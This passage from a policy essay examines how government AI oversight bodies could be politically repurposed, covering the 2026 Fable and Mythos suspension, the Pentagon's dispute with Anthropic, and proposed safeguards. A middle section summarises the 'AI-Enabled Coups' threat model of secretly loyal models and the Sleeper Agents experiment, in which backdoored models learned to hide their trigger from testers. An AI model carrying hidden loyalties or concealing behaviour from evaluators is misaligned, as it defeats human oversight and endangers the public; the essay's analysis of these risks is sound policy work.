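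The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Developers can decline to submit a model early, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the classified threshold, and that nobody outside the government will be able to comment on the criteria. It also expects that a voluntary process could become mandatory in practice, because companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

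The NSA keeps its benchmarks for hacking skills secret, as Soviet censors kept their list of forbidden information secret from writers. The NSA has a better reason, since publishing the benchmarks could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. The benchmarks also measure a capability that can cause damage, whereas China's model review tests political opinions directly. But outsiders cannot confirm that officials apply a secret threshold equally to companies they like and those they dislike.

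The terms of the review stayed private as well. Semafor reported that in August officials briefed invited companies on the framework without publishing it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". People in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not join the review because they knew too little about it.

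### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could already stop a model. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with more safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

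The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, that is, get around the safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the directive gave no specific details of the danger. The government did not publish the directive.

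Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the directive's likely legal basis as a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chipmakers that sold to China, but had never used one this broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that export law had governed transfers of technology, and that Lutnick extended it to merely using a model.

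The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give the government future models before release and to assign research teams to work on its concerns. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic may have wanted some of this cooperation anyway, but it had lost its best product for eighteen days when it agreed to a review that the president's order had called voluntary.

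It is unclear whether the motive was political. Anthropic had itself held back Mythos because of the danger, which supports the government's explanation, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its most advanced model. But Just Security found no clear reason for the directive to single out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The company had also refused an earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Publishing the directive and the evidence behind it would have helped settle the question.

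### Who gets a model first

By July the White House was also reportedly deciding who could use new models early. Anthropic had released Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations to find and repair flaws in their software, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies had chosen the participants themselves. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now had to approve the participant lists. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

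Officials may have good reasons to check who gets a powerful hacking tool, such as knowing that an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. But a place on the list is valuable, like a place on Russia's whitelist of approved websites. A bank or hospital that gets the model early can repair its software before attackers have a model as capable, while one that officials leave out stays exposed for longer. A government could use early access to reward friendly companies without publicly refusing anyone. There is no evidence so far that the US government has chosen participants for political reasons.

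### The Pentagon's label

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, dealt with Anthropic as a customer and as an authority responsible for military security, not as a safety regulator. The dispute is relevant because, according to one federal judge, the Pentagon used a power meant to protect against sabotage to punish criticism.

Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance that AI made possible.

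On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military, and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March.

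Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended these measures within a month, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. Her opinion relies largely on the government's own documents. In the four-page memo that was the Pentagon's entire justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, but the government backed away from that claim in court. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth finalised the label, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to an agreement.

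The law Hegseth used lets the military exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description, and that the law did not let Hegseth bar contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Hegseth said that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces operate. Michael said Anthropic had expected the military to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A military commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another. That argument justifies ending a contract, but it does not justify telling a company that sells boots to the army to stop using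 Claude in its accounts department.

Lin's ruling did not end the dispute, because the Pentagon had also applied the label under a 2018 law that sends legal challenges to a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one and found no constitutional violation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant the law to address deceptive sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could qualify as a risk simply by enforcing contract limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable.

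On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon maintains that the "supply chain risk" label remains in force. Michael said so publicly despite a judge's ruling to the contrary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

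The dispute could change how other companies behave, even if they never become targets. In April, an industry source said contractors feared that officials would disqualify them for past decisions or public positions, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. An AI developer with that fear might drop a safety restriction or stay silent about a government use it considers dangerous.

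### Buying neutral models

A government can also try to influence what models say. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology they should not promote. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the government can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

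The order applies only to government purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models, and a model may give a partisan answer if the user asks for one. Companies can still sell the public a model that officials consider "woke", whereas under China's model review they could not sell the public a model that failed the political tests.

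The order could still affect the public if developers adjusted their main models to avoid losing government sales. They could instead make separate versions for the government, as Anthropic already does with Claude for national security customers, but that costs money. Neutrality is also hard to define. Two officials could disagree about whether an answer on race or climate policy was biased, and the order's only named example comes from one side of American politics.

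The testing centre already measures political content in foreign models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the centre to check whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The result is plausible, as academic tests have also found political distortion in Chinese models. But the same staff could use the same methods to test whether American models agree with the president. The centre's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions, according to Axios.

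### Why hidden changes matter

A hidden change to a model could be more dangerous than an openly biased answer, which people can see and dispute. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that someone who seizes power normally needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did most of this work, a few people who controlled those systems could manage without the soldiers and officials.

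"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly train systems to be loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone, and that loyalty could spread if a compromised model helped to train its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities, such as planning or hacking, that no opponent could match.

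An experiment supports part of the argument about secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers used prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and trained the models not to show it, some models became better at recognising the true trigger and hid the behaviour in other tests. A tester who did not know the trigger might approve such a model.

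An honest oversight body could look for hidden loyalties that a company's chief executive or a foreign spy had inserted into a model, but a politically controlled one could knowingly approve the altered model. If it also held the weights or could change the training instructions, it might make the alteration itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about company leaders as well as heads of state, so abolishing the oversight body would not remove the danger they describe.

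Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and the scenario assumes that armed forces and governments hand over far more work to AI than they have so far. Secretly altering a leading model would also need skilled engineers, one of whom might reveal the change. But the general point about cooperation fits the historical cases. President Nixon's request to investigate his opponents' taxes failed because two officials refused to carry it out. A tax agency that used an AI system trained to obey the president might have no official in a position to refuse.

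### London and Brussels

The British and European bodies also sit inside government, but under different people and with different powers.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Who can direct it | The president and his appointees | A minister who answers to Parliament | The commissioners, who may not take instructions from national governments |
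| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | The Commission can demand information and access, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines |

The British institute has no more legal independence than the American centre. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His decision concerned the institute's priorities rather than its results. The institute has a larger budget than the American centre and has continued to publish test results, including unwelcome ones about leading American models. But it can publish them only as long as ministers allow it, because no statute guarantees its right to do so.

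The EU AI Office is backed by far stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can examine a general-purpose model through query access or ask for its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. A single national leader would find it hard to take control of the Commission, because each of the 27 member states nominates a commissioner and the European Parliament must approve them as a group. But the Commission is still a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based, and it could go easy on an American company for reasons unrelated to safety.

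### Where the older cases are a poor guide

Roskomnadzor, Russia's telecom regulator, could threaten an internet provider with the loss of its licence, and German health offices could apply to have a person sterilised. The American and British AI testing bodies have no comparable powers. If either came under complete political control, it could hide or distort test results and pass on what it had learned, but it could not block a model or punish a user. The EU AI Office's powers are closer to those of the older regulators.

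The targets are also better able to resist. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it could afford to sue the Pentagon in two courts at once, while the bank depositors in Zhengzhou could only complain online and to journalists. But wealth does not guarantee resistance. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it promised closer cooperation with the government, and Bove notes that open hostility could have endangered the sale.

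Abuse is harder to recognise in AI oversight than it was in Zhengzhou, because almost any order to restrict a powerful model will have a believable safety reason. The Zhengzhou depositors had no connection to the virus that officials cited, but the dangers cited against Fable and Mythos came from the models themselves.

Users of AI also have more alternatives than Soviet readers did. Anyone with suitable computers can download a model with public weights, and no government can recall every copy. But the strongest models come from a few companies that keep the weights private. A Soviet censor had to review each manuscript separately, while one change to a popular model can alter millions of conversations at once. Outsiders can test the public version for such a change, but not a copy that runs only inside a ministry.

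### If there were no oversight body

AI would still be political without an oversight body, because companies would decide who can use their models, what the models refuse and which test results the public sees. Before the White House took an interest in Mythos, Anthropic alone chose who could use it to look for flaws in software. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and shareholders may care more about revenue than safety. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety agreement, but his administration has not said how it will check whether they comply.

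The president would also keep his other powers. The Commerce Department took Fable offline and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic without an AI regulator. Just Security argues that unless the government adopts broader AI safety rules, private one-off directives may be the only tool the Commerce Department has. A regulator with published rules would at least have to say what a company had done wrong.

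This reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that a regulator's powers would replace the president's, when they could instead add to them. Ten days after the June order ruled out mandatory licensing under its own provisions, the Commerce Department used export law. A president who controlled both a licensing agency and the export office could use whichever was more convenient, and a technical finding from the agency would make an export order look better justified.

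The written records that the law requires of officials may matter more than whether a specialist agency exists. The law behind the Pentagon's first label required a written determination that the exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. Judge Lin could compare that document with the officials' emails and public statements. The Commerce Department kept its directive to Anthropic secret, so the public had only the company's description of it.

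## Which design choices would make an AI oversight body harder to repurpose?

Safeguards can mean that more people have to cooperate to carry out a president's improper order, and can make it more likely that someone outside the government finds out, but they can't stop the president from giving it. Each safeguard also has a drawback, usually that it reduces speed or the quality of the tests, and most have failed somewhere.

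### Narrowing what the body decides

A law can list the harms that justify restricting a model. Officials could then block a model because it helps people build biological weapons, but not because of its answers about the president. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft also covers only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Officials cannot apply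 a published threshold only to a critic, as they could with the NSA's classified threshold.

A narrow list can grow. Russia's blocklist began as a child protection measure and soon included political content. Officials can also use an innocent rule as a pretext, as the US Post Office did when it applied its rule on regular publication to *The Masses*. Pretexts will be easy to find in AI oversight, because a very capable model can usually help with cyberattacks.

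A narrow list also prevents the oversight body from acting on new dangers until legislators pass a new law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft for not letting the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. The list is also hard to write. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the approval system used for medicines would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it too simply, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are uncertain.

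Congress could also separate the people who test models from the people who act on the results. Anyone who wanted a false justification would then have to persuade two offices. Nazi Germany's health service, by contrast, took part in both assessing people for sterilisation and acting on those assessments. But separation achieves little if the second office accepts whatever the first tells it, as Turkish judges did when the wiretapping office asked them to block all of Google Sites.

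Separation can also leave the testers powerless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan that required the US testing centre to evaluate frontier models but did not let it block any. Developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have depended on the centre having enough staff, and a president can leave its posts empty.

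### Testing without taking the model

A government can lift a purpose limitation, as Congress did for the US census in 1942. Officials cannot hand over data that they never received, so a safer design leaves the weights and the user data with the developer and brings the tests there. Testers can work in several ways:

- They can send questions to the developer's own servers, including to a version of the model without safeguards.
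- They can submit examples for the developer to retrain the model on, and then question the retrained version. This tests how easily someone could remove the safeguards.
- They can run their own programs on the weights, inside a sealed computer at the developer's offices, and take away only the results. This lets them search the model's internal calculations for hidden behaviour.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors miss too much when they can only question a model, and that a company can give them deeper access without letting them copy the weights.

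To protect user data, a developer can search its own logs for a known method of attack and report only how many conversations match. It would have to withhold small numbers, because counts can help locate people without naming them. The US Census Bureau's block-by-block counts helped the army find Japanese Americans this way.

The main weakness of these methods is that testers depend on the developer, which could show them a tamer model than the one it sells. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file, makes this easier to detect because changing a single number in the file almost certainly produces a different code. The developer records the hash of the weights that the testers examined, and inspectors can later compare it with the hash of the weights in use. This check would become impractical if models changed constantly. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's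 AI Action Plan, suggests in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that weights may one day change by the hour and differ from user to user.

Some investigations will need more access, such as a copy of the weights after a serious accident. The law could require officials from several institutions to approve each request, and engineers can enforce the rule by splitting the decryption key among those officials. Suppose, for illustration, that each official would approve an improper request 30% of the time and be available to approve a proper one 90% of the time.

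| Who must approve | Improper requests that succeed | Proper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 30% | 90% |
| Any three of five officials | 16% | 99% |
| All three of three officials | 3% | 73% |

Requiring approval from any three of five officials stops more improper requests and fewer proper ones than relying on one official. Requiring unanimous approval from three officials stops nearly every improper request, but also more than a quarter of the proper ones. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one president appointed all five, they might all approve an improper request. In Zhengzhou, five people took part in turning the depositors' health codes red.

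A court or someone else outside the agency should log every request for its files. Otherwise a copied file may leave no trace that anyone can find, as with the list of 79 Japanese Americans that the Treasury received in 1943.

An AI oversight body needs a separate rule for dealing with intelligence services, because they have skills that its testers lack and a use for what the testers find. UNMOVIC, the second UN inspectorate in Iraq, accepted information from governments but gave none back. An AI oversight body could accept warnings and test questions from the NSA on the same terms. It would not share its model access, and it would have a set time to report each unpublished flaw to the company able to fix it.

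A rule that keeps results from intelligence services would deprive the body of some useful help. A service that never sees the results cannot tell whether its questions were any good, and may be less willing to supply more. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because such cooperation is secret. In the United States it would reverse current policy, because the June 2026 executive order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities.

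### Letting outsiders check the result

Under a rule of publication by default, the body would have to release every result within a set time, along with the method and the model version tested. The law would allow one exception, for details that would help someone carry out an attack. The body could report that a model broke into a simulated company network but leave out the commands it used. Brazil's deforestation figures survived a hostile president largely because anyone could download the satellite images. But Argentina published a false inflation rate for years, so the body would have to describe its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

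Officials would decide what counts as dangerous detail, so they could apply the exception too broadly. Publishing the hash of each withheld report on the day the testers finish it would be a partial remedy. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but a judge or a congressional committee that reads the report later can confirm that nobody has changed it since. The hash doesn't show that the report was correct. Even when officials withhold only the dangerous details, criminals can use the published scores to find out which models are good at hacking.

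Publishing a false result is riskier when a second evaluator may publish a different one. Foreign evaluators are especially useful because the president cannot dismiss them. PriceStats measured Argentine inflation from the United States, and Eurostat defended Greece's corrected deficit figure. But evaluators that all used the same tests would add little, because they could make the same mistakes, as Soviet psychiatrists from one school did. Each additional evaluator also creates another place from which someone, including a foreign intelligence service, could steal a model.

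### Judges, staff and expiry dates

If the government needed a court's approval before blocking a model, officials would have to go to court, as American film censors must under *Freedman v. Maryland*. Otherwise the developer would have to sue, as the magazine *The Masses* did. But judges with little technical knowledge may simply follow the experts, and Germany's hereditary health courts granted most requests for sterilisation.

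Courts are a weaker check when they hear only one side. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications that this court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. A court that reviews AI models would need to hear the developer and let the developer's lawyers see the evidence, including at least some of what is secret.

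Protections for staff who refuse or report an order can include a ban on retaliation, a complaints channel outside the agency and a right to sue. A fixed term helped the head of Brazil's health regulator contradict the president and keep his job. Legal independence did not protect Andreas Georgiou, the Greek statistician, from prosecution. Protections for staff also cover employees who are mistaken, or who object to priorities that an elected government is entitled to set.

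If a power has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote to keep it. The wartime law that opened American census records lapsed in 1947, and Congress let an expanded power to demand business records in terrorism and spying investigations expire in 2020. But Congress renewed Section 702, another surveillance power, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Regular renewal also gives companies repeated chances to weaken a law, and a power can run out in the middle of a crisis.

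Congress can also put an expiry date on a ban on state AI laws. A House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. During that time, the country would have had fewer regulators outside the president's control.

### What US law still permits

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot create the most obvious kind of independent regulator, an AI commission whose members the president can dismiss only for misconduct. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett summarised the new rule in her dissent in the Federal Reserve case, writing that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and that the president must then have full control of it. A body that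 could block a company's model would clearly qualify. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as perhaps the only exception.

Congress can still regulate what such a body does by listing the harms it may address, requiring written reasons, setting deadlines for publication and forbidding it from holding model weights. A president may dismiss an official who refuses to break these rules, but breaking them would still be illegal, and the developer could sue.

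Congress can also leave the final decision to people the president cannot fire. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, and Michigan Public notes that he cited the federal courts as an example. Requiring a judge's approval before a block is therefore legally sound.

Testing might even move to Congress. The Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress, and the president cannot remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so a similar testing office could examine models and publish results but not block any model. Nobody knows whether the current Court would let it compel companies to cooperate.

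The position of ordinary testers in the civil service is less certain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the *Slaughter* majority had not mentioned an exception for the protections that cover many federal workers. Even if these protections survive, the president controls the officials who apply them. In early 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, and a member of the board that hears civil servants' appeals. A tester would be safer with a right to take a case directly to federal court.

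### Ball's private auditors

In June 2026, while the Fable model was offline, Ball complained that nobody, not even the officials who approved models, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He proposes that the government license private auditors to check whether the largest AI companies follow their own safety plans. He argues that private auditors could pay experts more than the civil service does, buy computing power quickly and win more trust abroad. One might specialise in cyberattacks and another in how companies use AI to build better AI.

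The government could make certification compulsory or reward it, for example by buying models only from certified companies. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes an earlier version of the plan, in which private bodies would audit each developer once a year. Certified developers would be safe from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

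Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models, an approach he and Ramakrishnan had already argued for in 2025 (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). This is practical because companies release many models and change them often. It also means an auditor may examine how the whole company governs itself, not just how one product behaves.

Under this plan the president would no longer command the people who run the tests, but his appointees could still threaten an auditor's licence, so the licensing office would need the same safeguards as a testing agency. The other danger is regulatory capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business to whichever agency gave the highest ratings.

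Ball accepts that auditors would at first hold companies only to standards the companies had written, but he argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. He also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and had ties to Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification. These interests do not refute his argument, but the plan suits a company that would rather be audited than need a government licence.

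### Amodei's inspectors and speed limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a five-part plan on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access". The government could block a public release or the training of a new model, but only through a well-defined process, so that officials could not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

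Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work on site, and describes the blocking powers as close to a "license to train". With those powers, a government agency could stop a company from building a model even when no danger was imminent. No US testing body has had that much power over AI, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss the person who held it. Amodei's requirement for a defined process partly addresses this worry, but his list of harms ends with "other key national security risks", which could cover almost anything. Evaluators with the same access as employees would also be valuable recruits for an intelligence service.

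Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would find these rules easier to follow than some rivals would, since it has already begun working with embedded evaluators. It also has reason to want limits on officials who took its models offline. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

### The draft bill and its burden of proof

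The draft bill Anthropic circulated some weeks earlier gives the government much less power. Outside evaluators would examine each covered company every 180 days and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. To stop a model, the department would have to petition one federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports, and would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

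Among the plans discussed here, this one makes it hardest for a president to block a critic's model. Opponents of the plan replied that it also makes a dangerous model too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving such a model in use. The evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

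A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require evaluators to meet standards and obtain licences. Anthropic's own framework of June 2026 had also been stricter. It proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of "substantial" power. He also said the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse a blocking power, especially through threats, but thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests first. He wants the government to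 take a dangerous model offline immediately and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill after the backlash.

### Limiting the government itself

Libertarian writers start with the government's powers rather than the companies' duties. Londono (2026) argues in the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected speech. Adam Thierer opposes public ownership or central control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and prefers rules that apply to every industry. A president would find it harder to aim a general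 law against fraud or negligence at one AI company.

Both institutes oppose most regulation on principle, so they would probably have reached this conclusion without the events of 2026. General rules also tend to work after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if the damage is an epidemic. But the libertarian argument identifies a problem that the other plans mostly do not address. Limits on an AI oversight body do not bind the Commerce Department's export office or the Pentagon, which used the most aggressive methods of 2026.

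Civil-liberties groups may support more regulation of AI. Writing for the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. If such rules covered ministries as well as companies, they would address the risk of a government using its own private copy of a model against its citizens, which testing models before release misses. The rules would be hard to enforce, because the agencies with the most to hide can classify the evidence.

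### Delaying a critic's model

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has criticised the president, and the president tells an adviser to delay the company's next model. Suppose also that the oversight agency reports to the White House and tests models against a secret threshold. The adviser calls the head of the agency, who asks a tester to report that the model exceeds the threshold and then signs a letter telling the company to wait. The delay requires the cooperation of three people, the adviser, the agency head and the tester. The company cannot dispute a threshold it isn't allowed to see, and unless it complains, the public learns only that the model is late.

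Now suppose the agency has the safeguards. The law requires officials to log the adviser's call, and the head of the testing office must name a harm from the published list. A government tester and an outside evaluator run the same tests on the developer's machines. The head of a separate office decides whether to seek a block, a government lawyer files the petition, and a judge hears both sides. The president would then need help from seven people.

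| Person | Needed in the first agency | Needed in the second agency | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of the agency or testing office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government tester | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Outside evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Head of the deciding office | No | Yes | Yes |
| Government lawyer | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Judge | No | Yes | No |

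The government could file its petition without the outside evaluator's agreement, but the judge would see test results that contradicted it. The public could read the log, the scores, the petition and the judge's reasons. The evaluator and the judge are the only ones the president clearly cannot dismiss. They matter more than the total of seven, because he could eventually replace most of the others.

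The president wanted only a delay, however, and he might get one without a block by having the testers work slowly. As Ball points out, a company earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so even a month's delay would hurt it. The law could let the company release the model if the agency misses a deadline. But that rule would also help a president who wants to protect a friendly company with a dangerous model, because he could understaff the testing office and let the deadline pass. A better rule would give the work to another evaluator when the agency is late.

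He could also bypass the agency by having the Commerce Department send an export-control letter, as it did with Fable. Cimino confirmed that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls in place. To close this route, Congress would have to require the same court hearing for any order that takes a model away from users in the United States, whichever law the government cites.

### Secrecy, voters and emergencies

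An oversight body can keep its current test questions secret and still let outsiders check some of its work. It could publish its threshold and the kinds of task it tests, as a school publishes its pass mark and syllabus but not next year's exam questions. It could also release old questions once they are no longer useful to attackers. Companies might then train their models to stay just below the threshold, so the body would still need secret questions, and outsiders would still have to trust some of its marking.

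Voters have less control over an independent oversight body. If a private auditor or a judge wrongly clears a dangerous model, voters cannot remove them. But if elected leaders make every decision, they can use that power to punish one company. The best compromise is probably for Congress and the president to set by law which harms matter and how strict the tests should be, while people they cannot dismiss apply those rules to each company.

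In an emergency, waiting weeks for a court could be disastrous. American workplace safety law offers a precedent that both Cimino and Mowshowitz discuss. The Labor Department can ask a federal judge for an immediate order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer, but the order lasts no more than five days. An AI law could let officials suspend a model at once, with the suspension ending automatically after a few days unless a judge extended it. Fable was offline for eighteen days, but under this rule the government would have had to defend the Fable order in court within the first week. The law would also have to forbid a second emergency order based on the same evidence, or officials could keep renewing the suspension.

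If short suspensions need no prior approval, a president could abuse them, for example by timing one to spoil a product launch. That risk seems acceptable if the danger is a model that could help to start an epidemic, but not if the listed harms include anything vaguer.

### Without free courts or a free press

Many of these safeguards depend on a judge who will enforce them or a newspaper that will report a breach. If the government controls both, court approval becomes a formality, as it was for Soviet dissidents whom courts sent to psychiatric hospitals. Nobody can then enforce purpose limitation or staff protection. An expiry date offers little protection if the legislature renews whatever the government wants. A narrow list of harms also fails if officials can classify criticism as a cyberattack without challenge.

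Checks from abroad last longer than domestic ones. Foreign evaluators can still test any model they can reach over the internet, much as researchers measured Russia's filtering equipment from outside the country. Results are also hard to erase once people elsewhere have copied them. But foreign testers cannot examine a model that runs only inside a ministry, and their findings may not reach the people the model affects.

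Leaving weights and user data with developers also keeps helping for a while. A government that wants them must make a new demand, which the company's employees will know about, instead of quietly using what it already holds. A company with staff and computers in other countries might resist. But most of the leading developers are American, so a US government that was no longer constrained by its courts could order them to hand everything over.
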